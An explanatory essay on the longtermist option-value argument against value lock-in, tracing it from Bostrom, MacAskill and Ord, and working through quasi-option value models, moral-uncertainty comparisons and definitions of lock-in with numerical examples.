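# The option-value argument against value lock-in in longtermist writing

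## What the argument says and where it comes from

Nobody today knows for certain which values a civilization ought to live by, and people born later may understand the question better. If people alive now lock in the world's values, they make any mistakes in them permanent. So civilization should keep its values open to revision until it has had time to think them through.

The option-value argument against value lock-in comes from longtermism, a school of moral philosophy that developed around Oxford in the 2010s. Its defenders apply it to decisions that a civilization might get to make only once, such as whether and how to settle other star systems, or what goals to give machines that could pursue them for millions of years. The argument looks modest because people with any moral view can accept it if they admit that their view might be wrong. It is less clear whether the argument succeeds,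 since the people who leave a decision open will mostly not be the ones who make it, and their successors may want other things or judge no better.

### The terms

Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and a founder of the effective altruism movement, described it in the interview *Q and A with Will MacAskill* as a case for caring about the very long run and for thinking that people can influence it. Academic versions are stronger. *A Research Agenda for the Global Priorities Institute* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2020) defines longtermism as the claim that effects on the very long-term future are the main thing that makes one available policy better than another. Both versions rely on how many people could live in the future. Earth may have half a billion habitable years left,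 and if a person's welfare matters equally whenever that person lives, then nearly all the people whose welfare matters have not been born yet.

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral view is correct. Someone can know every detail of a battery hen's life and still be unsure whether its suffering matters. In an interview published by Wiblin and Harris (2018) as *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters*, MacAskill complained that moral philosophers tend to behave like football fans, picking a favourite theory and then acting as though no other could be true. He put his own confidence in consequentialism, the family of views on which only outcomes make an act right or wrong, at about 50 percent. Someone this uncertain has reason to learn more before doing anything drastic.

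The idea does not depend on there being moral facts, because people can also be wrong about the preferences they would have after an ideal process of reflection. MacAskill (2025) suggests in *Better Futures* that people who think there are no moral facts can take "the correct moral view" to mean those preferences.

Value lock-in is an event after which the values that guide powerful actors are very likely to stay within a much narrower range than before. An example would be a world government that could enforce its founding creed forever. It is harder to say how likely any such arrangement is to last and what should count as "narrower".

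Toby Ord, also a philosopher at Oxford, uses the term "existential security" for a state that longtermists would like to see instead, in which the risk of extinction or permanent ruin is close to zero and stays there. Keeping the risk low matters as much as lowering it. *What is existential security*, a summary of Ord's account, reproduces his arithmetic. At a steady risk of 1 percent per century, civilization would last another hundred centuries on average, which is about 5 percent of the time humanity has already existed. If the risk started at 1 percent and then fell by a tenth every century, the chance of never suffering such a catastrophe would be over 90 percent, however many centuries passed.

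A civilization that had reached that kind of safety could take the time for a long reflection, a proposed period in which people work out what is valuable before taking irreversible steps.

Option value is the extra expected value of being able to choose later, with more knowledge, instead of committing now. Suppose a family buys a house with an old oak that darkens the kitchen. They think they would rather have the light, but a felled oak would take a century to replace, so they wait a year. In August they may find that the garden is bearable only because of the shade. If they still want the light after that year, they can fell the tree then, and they will only have lived with a dark kitchen for a little longer. Waiting can make sense even if they think they will probably fell the tree.

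Environmental economists developed the idea of option value in the 1960s and 1970s for choices such as whether to dam a wild valley. A society that leaves the valley alone can still build the dam in twenty years, but it cannot get the valley back after building.

People usually remember two of the conditions, uncertainty and irreversibility. *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, an excerpt from a master's thesis in philosophy, adds that somebody must be able to act on the new information when it arrives. The family with the oak meets all of these conditions as long as they stay. If they sell the house after six months, the decision passes to the buyer, who may want the tree gone regardless.

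### From Bostrom to *Better Futures*

In 2013, Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who did most to make existential risk a field of study, gave the statement of the argument that later writers tend to cite first. He reasoned that people who are deeply unsure of their ultimate aims should see "a great option value in preserving – and ideally improving – our ability to recognize value". He thought the best plan was to ensure there would be a future humanity with great powers and an inclination to use them wisely, which required preventing existential catastrophes.

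Bostrom defined existential catastrophe broadly, to include both extinction and any permanent and drastic failure of intelligent life to realise its potential, so a bad enough lock-in would qualify. *Extinction risk reduction has little option value* points out, however, that our descendants must survive to be wise but may survive without being wise, and that Bostrom's passage does not discuss this second case.

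MacAskill's 2014 doctoral work, quoted in the same excerpt, applied the idea more narrowly to extinction. He wrote that if humanity survives, it can always let itself die out or shrink its numbers later, but it cannot come back from extinction. Someone who suspects that the human future will contain more bad than good therefore still has a reason to delay extinction, because the stakes are enormous and a few more centuries of thought should give people better evidence about whether the bad will outweigh the good.

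By the time of the 2018 interview with Wiblin and Harris on the podcast of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, the argument had developed from a reason to survive into a plan for what to do afterwards. MacAskill began with past moral errors, using Aristotle as his example. Aristotle was very clever, spent his life working out how people should live, and was ahead of his time on many subjects. Yet he thought slavery was justified because some people could have good things in life only if others were slaves. If Aristotle could be so wrong, MacAskill argued, people today are probably making equally large mistakes without noticing. He concluded that they should give a lot of weight to "moral option value", both by doing more moral philosophy and by keeping choices open.

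The example of Aristotle and slavery is good evidence that sincere and intelligent people can confidently hold terrible views. It was also meant to show that time and reflection correct such views, but it is weaker evidence for that. Slavery outlived Aristotle by more than two thousand years, despite plenty of reflection in that time.

The plan was the long reflection. In MacAskill's picture humanity first brings the risk of extinction down to almost nothing and acquires far better technology and knowledge of the world. Then, before it spreads to the stars or builds civilization in any one particular way, perhaps ten billion people spend 10,000 years debating what is of value. They would settle as little as possible in advance, including the method by which they argue. In the meantime they could pursue things that look good on almost any view, such as better factual knowledge and a greater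 capacity for empathy. If some disagreements never went away, they could divide things up, with part of civilization given over to art and ordinary flourishing and another part to pure bliss. (Robert Wiblin asked whether this meant turning entire planets over to academic philosophers. MacAskill conceded that the conclusion might look self-serving, coming from one.)

He also thought the idea could encourage cooperation, apart from anything people might learn from it. People who disagree about the ideal future can still agree to work out the answer before anyone acts on one. The long reflection was supposed to give people with very different values a shared goal, when they would otherwise compete to impose their own visions.

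To make 10,000 years of reflection sound reasonable, MacAskill compared humanity to a person choosing a career, who would surely spend at least a few minutes thinking about it first. The proportions support the comparison. If civilization has a billion years ahead of it, 10,000 years is the same share of that time as seven hours of an eighty-year life. The comparison is less helpful in that a person who thinks about careers goes on to have the career, whereas 10,000 years is about four hundred generations, so the people who finished the reflection would never have known those who began it.

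Later in 2018 he gave a fuller account in another podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill*. Asked where society ought to be heading, he said that the key thing was "to punt it" to people with more time. To explain why the answer matters so much, he compared two similar moral theories, one on which the best outcome gives people what they want and one on which it gives them the most pleasant experiences. The two recommend nearly the same things today, because what people want generally makes them feel better. With few limits on technology, MacAskill thought, they might recommend quite different universes, so small moral errors that hardly matter now could become very large.

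MacAskill also said that people would not be keeping their options open if they had obedient AI systems clever enough to run the economy and simply told them to figure out what is right and do it. He called this reckless, even though he is sympathetic to the view that there are moral truths for such systems to find. He would have the systems supply arguments, and perhaps new kinds of experience to learn from, while humans kept the decisions or gave them up only gradually over a very long time. He thought that anything like the long reflection was very unlikely to happen, but that careful work could improve the odds.

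At this point the idea existed mostly in conversation. The Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford that MacAskill had helped to set up, put it on a formal list of research topics in early 2019. The institute's *Introducing GPI's new research agenda* (2019) confirms the date. MichaelA (2020) reproduces the passage in *Quotes about the long reflection*. In it, the institute asks whether humanity is in a situation that warrants a long reflection, or is likely to be in one, and if so, how people should go about it. The passage cites MacAskill's 2018 remarks and a piece by Gregory Lewis, *The not-so-Long Reflection?*, which a commenter on MichaelA's post had known only as an unpublished draft. MichaelA found very few public discussions of the idea when searching in March 2020.

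Ord's book *The Precipice* came out that same month and gave the idea its first detailed treatment. He set out a three-phase strategy for humanity, starting with existential security, followed by the long reflection and then what he calls achieving our potential. This order follows from the argument, since humanity has no time for a slow debate if it might be wiped out next century, and it may pursue the wrong grand vision if it doesn't hold that debate first.

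Ord's version is less austere than MacAskill's ten billion debaters, since life and progress in most areas would carry on. His model is the Renaissance, a set of intellectual projects that ran for centuries across many fields. He does not require a final answer before anyone acts. People would need only enough confidence in the broad shape of their aim before each bold step that might prove irreversible. He proposes "minimising lock-in" as a guiding principle, with an exception for options that destroy all the others, such as deliberately causing human extinction. Ord would rather not abolish even that option outright. A delay, or a rule requiring a large supermajority, would guard against folly and still leave room for the remote possibility that later people found good reason to choose extinction.

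His optimism rests on history, as MacAskill's does. In *The Long Reflection*, an extract from the book, Ord (2020) writes that it can be hard to tell from one year to the next whether things are improving, but that over centuries persecution and intolerance have clearly declined while personal freedom and political equality have grown. He adds that even the most progressive countries have a long way to go, and points to the billions of animals in the modern meat industry. In an interview about the book, which a commenter on MichaelA's post quotes, Ord said that the reflection would have to produce a consensus that people in a thousand years could be expected to share, and that present political debate falls well short of that standard.

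In 2022, MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* made lock-in, until then a background concern, a central one. The economist Robin Hanson quotes the relevant passages at length in a critical review, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. MacAskill worries that advanced AI could let a ruling group keep its values in place indefinitely, because software does not age and can be copied exactly. He argues that people should therefore make as much moral progress as they can before any lock-in. The long reflection reappears as an ideal to aim for, "a stable state of the world in which we are safe from calamity". MacAskill also acknowledges what he calls the lock-in paradox, that preventing a thorough lock-in of values would require locking in some institutions and ideas. He would protect free speech, among other things, so that better arguments can spread.

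*Better Futures*, a series of essays from August 2025 that MacAskill wrote partly with Fin Moorhouse, argues that improving the quality of the future deserves roughly as high a priority as ensuring survival. Suppose humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving this century, and that the future it then gets is only a tenth as good as the best it could achieve. Removing all the risk to survival would add 20 percentage points to the chance of a future worth 10 percent of the maximum, a gain of 2 percent. Making the future as good as possible if humanity survives would gain 72 percent, or 36 times as much. The figures are illustrative, though MacAskill says they are close to his own views. He does not rank quality above survival, because quality is probably harder to improve. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) also argues against Bostrom's older principle that impartial altruists concerned with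 the long term should make reducing existential risk their only priority.

Although MacAskill thinks the quality of the future matters so much, he argues that committing to a particular vision of it today would be a great mistake. People have "almost no idea", he writes, what the best feasible futures would look like. He proposes aiming for a halfway stage he calls viatopia, from which society can steer itself towards something near the best, whatever that turns out to be. Viatopia would probably have very low existential risk, many moral outlooks thriving side by side, many futures still available and careful procedures for major decisions. The long reflection appears only in a footnote, as one proposal for what viatopia might look like. The final essay covers practical measures for keeping options open.

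The series contains a tension that the earlier statements did not. MacAskill wants to leave the choice to later people, but he and Moorhouse also argue that later people are unlikely, by default, to reach a near-best future, so the case no longer relies on confidence that they will choose well. The two positions are compatible if fixing values now would lead to an even worse outcome, or if work done now can improve the later choice.

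### How long the reflection would last

Estimates of how long a long reflection would take differ by a factor of several thousand. The encyclopedia entry *Long reflection* on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, collects several of them, including one from Wei Dai, who writes about AI and philosophy on LessWrong.

| Who proposed it | Where and when | Length |
|---|---|---|
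| MacAskill | Interview with Wiblin and Harris, January 2018 | 10,000 years, or tens of thousands |
| MacAskill | Future of Life Institute interview, September 2018 | Perhaps a million years |
| Wei Dai | LessWrong, February 2019 | Thousands or millions of years |
| Global Priorities Institute | Research agenda, 2019 | Perhaps tens of thousands of years |
| Ord | *The Precipice*, 2020 | Centuries, or more |
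| MacAskill | *What We Owe the Future*, 2022 | Many centuries |

None of these estimates comes with a calculation. Ord calls his a guess, and says that decisions about settling other galaxies, which would take millions of years to reach, might deserve longer. MacAskill's million years was an offhand remark in conversation, and the figure he published four years later was far smaller. MichaelA suspected that people should, and probably would, spend less than 10,000 years on reflection.

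Longtermists can be so relaxed about how long the question stays open because the future that follows is so long. A million years is a tenth of one percent of a billion, or about a month in an eighty-year life. It is under half a minute of that life if the whole is the hundred trillion years that MacAskill gives for the stars to burn out. But the difference between three centuries and a million years is enormous for the people who have to keep the question open, because some human institutions have lasted for centuries but none has lasted ten thousand years.

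### Three claims that people run together

"Keep our options open" can mean at least three things in this literature, and an objection to one may not apply to the others.

One version of the argument is that humanity should survive so that it can choose. MacAskill argued this in 2014, and many readers interpret Bostrom's passage the same way. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, a 2023 forum post, presents this version in order to criticize it. People unsure whether the future will be good might keep civilization going, learn more, and decide later whether to end it. Critics addressed this version first, and some of their objections also apply to the others.

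Another option-value argument holds that humanity should leave its values unfixed so that later people can choose better ones. This requires humanity to survive, but survival is far from sufficient. A permanent worldwide tyranny could keep the species alive for a billion years without ever letting it choose its values. A person can also accept this argument without having any view on extinction, since even someone who assumes humanity will survive still has to ask whether the survivors should make their morality permanent.

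Someone might also value an open future for its own sake. They might value a variety of moral outlooks as others value a variety of species, or believe that each generation has a right to govern itself, however it uses that right. Some longtermist wording suggests this view. Ord's principle of minimising lock-in could appeal to someone who holds it, as could the many outlooks that thrive side by side in viatopia.

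A thought experiment shows how this last position differs from the claim about values. If people somehow learned beyond any doubt which values were best, anyone who had kept the question open only to answer it well would have no reason to wait and should fix those values as firmly as possible, but people who value openness for its own sake would still object.

The option-value argument against value lock-in is that values should be left open so that later people can choose better ones. The argument depends on results, so evidence can count against it. It holds only if leaving values open leads people, on average, to settle on better values than they could by fixing them now, and if the improvement is large enough to outweigh the disadvantages of waiting.

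## Setting out the premises and calculating the value of waiting

Leaving values open leads to better ones only if several separate things are true. Written out in full, the argument has six premises:

1. People alive now are uncertain which values are right.
2. If they fix values now, nobody can undo it, but if they leave values open, somebody can still fix them later.
3. Later decision-makers will know more about which values are right.
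4. Later decision-makers will aim at the same standard by which people now would judge the outcome.
5. Later decision-makers will be able to put their choice into effect.
6. Waiting costs less than the extra knowledge is worth.

If all six premises hold, people alive now should leave their values open. The conclusion depends on every one of them. For example, if a later generation could repeal a settlement, people could adopt their best guess today and leave corrections to their grandchildren. Waiting would also be useless if governments ignored what moral philosophy had learned, even after ten thousand years of excellent work.

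Short statements of the argument usually cover uncertainty, irreversibility and the growth of knowledge. In a passage Hanson quotes in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, MacAskill writes that it would be worth spending many centuries "to ensure that we've really figured things out" before locking in values. He doesn't estimate how much would be lost by waiting. He also leaves out the premises about shared standards and the power to act, which are easy to miss because "we" refers both to the people who would begin the wait and to the people who would end it centuries later.

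Bostrom's 2013 statement comes closer to the full list because it mentions both power and wisdom. But he offered these as goals, and someone deciding whether to wait also needs to know how likely they are to be achieved.

### The two-period model

Economists have a precise account of when waiting is worthwhile. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and a separate paper by Claude Henry from the same year show how cost-benefit analysis should change when a choice is irreversible and its consequences are uncertain. *Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) restates the model using a tract of wild land.

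A planner has to decide whether to develop a piece of land or preserve it, over two periods, the present and the future. Land developed now stays developed, but if the planner preserves it now, they can choose again in the second period. The planner knows the benefits of each use in the first period. The benefits in the second are uncertain for now, because nobody yet knows, for instance, whether a valuable plant grows there, but the planner will know them by the time that period begins.

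Let P1 and D1 be the first-period benefits of preserved and developed land, and P2 and D2 the second-period benefits. E stands for the expected value, the average over all the possibilities weighted by their probabilities, and "max" for the larger of two amounts. The planner's options are then worth:

- Develop now: D1 + E[D2]
- Preserve now, learn nothing, then choose: P1 + max(E[P2], E[D2])
- Preserve now, learn, then choose: P1 + E[max(P2, D2)]

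The last two lines differ only in the order of averaging and choosing. A planner who learns nothing has to pick one use for the land and accept its average result, while a planner who learns can pick whichever use turns out to be better in each case. The informed planner does at least as well on average, since they could always ignore the news and make the uninformed choice.

Quasi-option value is the difference between those two lines, E[max(P2, D2)] − max(E[P2], E[D2]). It measures what the planner can expect to gain from learning if the choice about the land is still open. Fisher (1997) explains in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that Arrow and Fisher chose the name to distinguish it from an earlier "option value" that depended on people's dislike of risk. Quasi-option value doesn't depend on that dislike, so a planner who is indifferent to risk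 has the same reason to count what they might learn.

Fisher and Hanemann applied the model to a wild relative of corn found in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. Unlike ordinary corn, the plant is perennial, so breeders might use it to produce a crop that farmers needn't replant every year. Using partly invented figures, Fisher and Hanemann put the expected future benefits of developing the land at $3.111 billion and those of preserving it at only $0.763 billion. The quasi-option value still came to $328 million. The planner should therefore develop at once only if development beats preservation by more than that amount in the first period, whereas a planner who ignored the possibility of learning would develop for any advantage.

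The value of waiting isn't always large enough to matter much. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty about their value justified more conservation. But quasi-option value affected the decision considerably less than ordinary questions did, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world.

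Fisher and Hanemann assume that what the planner learns does not depend on developing the land, and they call this assumption very important. It suits their example, because botanists discover what a plant is good for by studying it, and clearing its habitat would teach them nothing. The assumption may not hold when the choice concerns values instead of land, because people learn some of what they know about a way of life by living it. A civilization that only debated its options might learn rather little about them.

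The model also treats the choice as all or nothing. Fisher and Hanemann prove that the prospect of learning makes immediate development less attractive when the planner must develop either the whole tract or none of it. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that when people can commit by degrees, this result holds more widely than economists had generally recognized, but fails if people are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another. A society can fix some of its values and leave others open, so the model doesn't show that the prospect of learning counts against every partial commitment.

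### When learning is valuable but waiting is a mistake

A positive quasi-option value is not enough to justify waiting. The value is never negative, and if a positive figure were enough, nobody should ever perform surgery or do anything else irreversible while there was something useful left to learn.

The quasi-option value can't justify waiting by itself because it leaves out what is lost by waiting. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, gives an example in which a project costs 1 and is equally likely to pay 4 or nothing. Doing it now is worth 1 on average. Someone who waits a period will learn the payoff and go ahead only in the good case, for an average gain of 1.5. But if a benefit next period counts for half as much as the same benefit today, waiting is worth only 0.75, and going ahead now is better. The quasi-option value is still 0.25, because someone who had already decided to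 wait would benefit from learning the payoff before choosing.

In Traeger's example, waiting is better only if a benefit next period is worth more than two thirds as much as the same benefit today. His general rule compares the value of acting now with the sum of the quasi-option value and what he calls the simple option value. The simple option value is the value of being able to carry out the project later without having learned anything. In the case just described, the quasi-option value is 0.25 and the simple option value is 0.5. Their sum is less than the value of acting now, which is 1, so delay is a mistake.

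Fisher and Hanemann reach the same conclusion by a different argument. If developing immediately is best even when the planner could learn by waiting, the information is worth nothing to the planner, because it would not change the decision. The quasi-option value can still be positive, because it is the value of information to a planner who has held off developing.

### A worked example

The same method gives a rough calculation for value lock-in. Suppose a civilization can settle its values in one of two ways. Settlement A would organize it around giving people what they want, and settlement B around giving them the most pleasant experiences. MacAskill compared these two theories in 2018. A is right with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. The right settlement is worth 100 and the wrong one 20. This calculation ignores the possibility that the civilization never settles the question.

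People who had to choose today would choose A, which is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68. If they instead leave the choice to a later decision-maker who aims at the right settlement and picks it with an accuracy of 0.8, waiting is worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 = 84. If there is also a 5 percent chance that civilization loses everything in the meantime, the value of waiting falls to 0.95 × 84 = 79.8.

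| Choice | Calculation | Expected worth |
|---|---|---|
| Fix B now | 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 20 | 52 |
| Fix A now | 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 | 68 |
| Wait safely, accuracy 0.8 | 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 | 84 |
| Wait with a 5% risk, learn nothing, choose A | 0.95 × 68 | 64.6 |
| Wait with a 5% risk, accuracy 0.8 | 0.95 × 84 | 79.8 |

The option value of waiting, compared with fixing A now, is therefore 79.8 − 68 = 11.8. The quasi-option value is larger, at 79.8 − 64.6 = 15.2, because it compares waiting and learning with waiting without learning. The difference of 3.4 is the amount by which a 5 percent risk reduces the expected value of a settlement worth 68.

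Writers don't always distinguish the two figures. The OECD uses "quasi-option value" for the net gain, which here would be 11.8. *Option value* (2023), an entry on the EA Forum, warns that a positive option value is ambiguous unless the writer explains which measure it is. The net figure shows whether to wait, since waiting is best whenever it is above zero. The larger figure can mislead. If the risk of losing everything were 25 percent, the larger figure would still be 12, but waiting would be worth only 63 and people should fix A at once. With these numbers, waiting stops being the better choice at a risk of about 19 percent.

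The result also depends on how accurate the later decision-maker is. Without any risk, waiting is better only if that accuracy exceeds 0.6, because choosing A automatically would be right 60 percent of the time. With the 5 percent risk, the threshold rises to about 0.645. It rises further if people today are more confident in A. If they already thought A was 80 percent likely to be right, fixing it would be worth 84, and a later decision-maker with an accuracy of 0.8 would be no more likely to choose correctly.

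A decision-maker in the land model can't fall below the threshold, since a planner who learns something unhelpful will just make the original choice. Later people could fall below it, because they might forget what earlier generations knew or be swayed by clever but mistaken arguments. With an accuracy of 0.5, waiting would be worth 60 even if it were perfectly safe, 8 less than fixing A now. The economists' proof that learning never hurts covers one planner who becomes better informed, so it doesn't apply to a series of different people who may or may not become better informed.

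The value of waiting can also drop quickly when a civilization's sources of moral knowledge are less reliable. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord 2020) illustrates this with the head of a foundation who has $10 million to give either to malaria prevention or to campaigns to get hens out of cages. She is 99 percent sure that uncaging hens has no moral value, but gives a 1 percent chance to the view that a hen's year outside a cage is worth a hundredth of a healthy year of human life. Given those beliefs, the malaria grant has the higher expected value, equivalent to 100,000 healthy years of human life, compared with 38,000 for the hen campaigns. Knowing for certain whether hens matter would be worth up to $3.7 million to her.

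She can't know for certain, but she can study the philosophical arguments. If she thinks the weight of argument is right 90 percent of the time, studying the arguments is worth about $2.3 million. At 75 percent it is worth about $300,000. At 70 percent it is worth nothing, because she would fund malaria prevention even if the arguments favoured the hens. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord admit that the reliability of moral philosophy is hard to estimate. They suggest that people look at how often study has changed their minds and how much it has improved their decisions. That is reasonable for someone who has read philosophy for ten years, but nobody has such a record for a civilization that has debated its values for ten thousand years.

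The result also depends on the gap between 100 and 20. If the wrong settlement were worth 90, fixing A now would be worth 96, and waiting with a 5 percent risk would be worth only 93.1. The case for patience therefore depends on MacAskill's claim that small moral errors could become very large. If most reasonable settlements would turn out about equally well, people should choose one without waiting.

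The value of an option depends on the baseline, meaning what would happen without it, and the baseline isn't always that people fix their own best guess. If they hold back from fixing A and a rival then fixes B, the outcome is worth 52. Preventing the rival from fixing B, so that the question stays open, would gain 27.8, more than twice as much as before, even though the later decision-maker is no wiser.

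In each of these calculations, the later decision-maker has the right aim and the power to act on it. If later people hold different values, the figure of 84 no longer measures what waiting is worth by the standards of the people who waited.

### Comparing stakes across moral theories

The benefits in the land model can be measured in dollars, but the 100 and 20 in the example are amounts of moral value, and people are uncertain about what has moral value. So the calculation requires a way to add up value across theories that disagree about what value is.

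A common proposal is to maximize expected choiceworthiness, where an option's choiceworthiness is how strongly morality favours it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* explains, this means asking how good each option would be if a given moral theory were true, multiplying by the probability that the theory is true, and adding up the results across theories. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord use the same measure to value moral learning. They take the expected choiceworthiness of the decision a person would make with the new information and subtract that of the decision they would make without it.

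Some philosophers reject the whole approach. They hold a view the encyclopedia calls externalism, on which what people ought to do depends on the true moral principles and on their beliefs about ordinary facts, but not on their doubts about morality. If this is right, moral uncertainty gives people no reason to wait, and those who happen to have the correct values should act on them, however unsure they feel. The usual reply is that people can't easily find out which principles are true and have to decide somehow. This reply seems especially strong when the decision is permanent.

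For those who accept the approach, the main difficulty is comparing how much is at stake on different theories. In an example from *Moral Uncertainty*, ordinary morality treats killing someone as 1,000 times as bad as letting someone die, while a rival theory treats the two as equally bad. On the rival theory, letting someone die could be as bad as people generally think killing is, or killing could be no worse than people generally think letting someone die is. There is 1,000 times as much at stake on the first version as on the second. Someone who gives the rival theory a 10 percent chance needs to know which version they have in mind.

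The worked example avoids this problem by assuming that the right settlement is worth 100 and the wrong one 20 whichever theory is true. Suppose instead that twice as much is at stake if B is right, so that B is then worth 200 and A is worth 40. Fixing A now is worth 76 and fixing B now is worth 92, so people who think A is more likely to be right should still prefer to fix B. Safe waiting with an accuracy of 0.8 is worth 117.6, which is still better than fixing either now.

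Waiting is no longer the better choice if ten times as much is at stake when B is right. Fixing B now is then worth 412 and waiting is worth 386.4, because in the cases where B is right, the later decision-maker wrongly picks A one time in five, losing 800 each time. A later decision-maker who took the stakes into account could avoid those mistakes by choosing B whatever the evidence suggested, but then the evidence would have been no use. If beliefs about A and B and the quality of the later evidence stay the same, fixing B now becomes better than waiting once the exchange rate between the two theories passes six to one.

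Philosophers have proposed several ways of setting that exchange rate, one of which is to look for something that both theories value. Someone unsure whether beauty has value in addition to welfare can treat a unit of welfare as worth the same either way and use it to compare the two theories. This may work for settlements A and B, which both concern how well people's lives go. It helps much less in comparing a theory about welfare with one about duties that nobody may break.

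Another answer is that all moral theories measure choiceworthiness on one universal scale, so we are uncertain only about where each option falls on it. The encyclopedia notes that it is far from obvious that rival theories share a scale, or what evidence could show where a theory belongs on it. A more mechanical method gives each theory influence in proportion to its probability by rescaling the theories' scores to have the same spread (variance) over all possible options. But the possible options are infinite, and there may be no principled way to decide how much each should count in measuring the spread.

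Some moral theories don't provide scores. A Kantian might hold that an act is forbidden without holding that it is ten times as wrong as another. Voting methods can combine theories that only rank their options, much as elections combine voters' rankings of candidates. But a ranking of settlements isn't enough to determine whether a better one is worth a 5 percent risk of losing everything.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, argues that following whichever theory seems most likely can lead people through a sequence of choices that is worse, in expected moral value, than the opposite sequence on every theory they give any credence to. He finds the same problem in other rules that avoid comparing stakes across theories, including the one that equalizes variance. His objection matters particularly here because keeping values open is a plan for making a sequence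 of choices.

A theory that people think has one chance in a thousand of being true can also dominate the calculation if it implies high enough stakes. The calculation might then favor fixing some value at once, or making almost any sacrifice to keep a question open. The encyclopedia discusses two standard responses, ignoring very small probabilities and putting a ceiling on value, but both have odd consequences. Ignored risks can add up, and a ceiling would imply that saving one person matters less if someone has already saved a great many others.

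None of this shows that waiting is a mistake, and later people might also learn to compare the stakes better. But anyone who says the expected gain from moral learning is enormous has already chosen an exchange rate between moral theories, and should explain the choice.

### When waiting closes options

MichaelA (2023) argues in *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* that delay often reduces an action's benefits gradually, and sometimes removes the chance to act altogether. People who argue for keeping options open often talk as though waiting had neither effect. The post concerns much smaller decisions than value lock-in, such as whether a movement should seek new recruits or discuss a sensitive issue in public, but the point also applies to constitutions. The founders of a new state might write term limits into its basic law at the first convention, when nobody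 yet holds office. If they wait ten years, they may need the consent of a president who commands the army.

Climate policy has the same structure. As the OECD chapter points out, governments that postpone action avoid spending money they can't recover, but the planet keeps warming in the meantime, which may also be irreversible. Governments therefore have no choice that keeps every option open.

The worked example can include this kind of loss. Suppose waiting carries no risk of catastrophe, but there is a 20 percent chance that somebody else fixes settlement B before the later decision-maker can choose. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 84 + 0.2 × 52 = 77.6, which is still more than the 68 from fixing A now. If the chance is 50 percent, waiting is also worth 68 and has no advantage.

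MichaelA also stresses that delay can be better than acting now only if people can make a better-informed decision later or if the action itself will do more good later. The six premises cover only the first possibility. A settlement could become more valuable with time even if nobody learned anything new about ethics, for instance because people had built institutions that could run it fairly. MichaelA thinks that waiting sometimes increases the good an action does but more often reduces it.

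As a middle course, people can sometimes try a version of a risky action that offers less benefit but is easier to reverse, and use it to learn how the full version would go. For values, this might mean letting one city or one generation live under new rules before extending them to everyone. Such a trial would also help if people can learn about a way of life only by living it, although a generation may be too short to show what a permanent settlement would do.

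MichaelA suspects that these qualifications often wouldn't change the final decision. The most important one for value lock-in is that reversibility comes in degrees, depending on how much of an action's effect would remain if people later came to regret it. Some effects fade without upkeep, as when a campaign gets politicians interested in an issue and other business then pushes it off the agenda. People can also try to undo an effect deliberately, though MichaelA expects this to matter less than fading. A settlement that would wear off by itself in two hundred years does much less damage than the wrong choice in the example, which loses 80 out of 100 and can never be revisited.

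## Testing whether the choice would be permanent

The case for waiting weakens if later generations can easily repeal a bad settlement. In the worked example, fixing settlement A now avoids the 5 percent risk of catastrophe from waiting. If a later decision-maker with an accuracy of 0.8 can replace A with B, and the switch itself loses no value, fixing A now is worth 84, compared with 79.8 for waiting. The later decision-maker will prefer B 44 percent of the time, so if the switch itself reduces value by 5, fixing A now is still worth 81.8. Waiting is better only if the switch would reduce value by more than about 9.5.

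Evidence for B would be misleading 27 percent of the time, so switching to B on that evidence would gain only about 36 on average. If the cost of switching is higher than that, the later decision-maker will keep A whatever the evidence, making A permanent in practice even though switching is allowed.

People may also be unsure how permanent a settlement will be. If A might be permanent but could otherwise be replaced without loss, waiting is better only if the chance that A is permanent is above about 26 percent. With these numbers, the argument requires more than a remote possibility that a mistake would be permanent, but not certainty.

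### What counts as lock-in

The most detailed discussion of the subject is *AGI and Lock-in* by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, which Forethought, a research organization where MacAskill works, dates to October 2022. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do more or less any intellectual work that people can. The paper makes the idea of a narrowing range more exact. It defines global value lock-in as a situation in which powerful actors once had many different values open to them, but it has become very unlikely that any of them will ever adopt values from outside a much smaller set.

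This definition concerns the values of the powerful, so it can apply to a world where most people privately disagree with their rulers. It also allows for change within limits, as in a society that swings between boom and bust forever. The definition doesn't specify how much the set of values has to shrink, so there is no sharp line between lock-in and ordinary influence.

MacAskill thinks this is the best definition available, but he finds the word "lock-in" awkward. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the fourth essay of *Better Futures*, he explains that the word suggests a state nobody can leave. In some of the scenarios that worry him most, the people in power could change their minds and reform society at any time, but they never do. He prefers the term "persistent path-dependence", meaning effects that could easily have turned out otherwise, last for a meaningful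 fraction of civilization's lifetime, and predictably change how good the future will be.

Someone judging whether a choice is permanent should check both whether a later decision-maker could reverse it and whether they would be willing to. The planner in the land model develops the valley as soon as the news favors it, but a ruler may have the option of reform for a million years without using it.

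### A constitution enforced by AI

In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, asks why the many rulers who wanted their arrangements to last forever all failed. They died, and their heirs wanted different things. New generations replaced the people they had persuaded or frightened. Rulers also couldn't watch everyone, and droughts and shortages disrupted their plans. Karnofsky thinks advanced technology could remove all of these sources of change, though he is less sure about attacks by other societies. He says he is far from confident in this part of his thinking.

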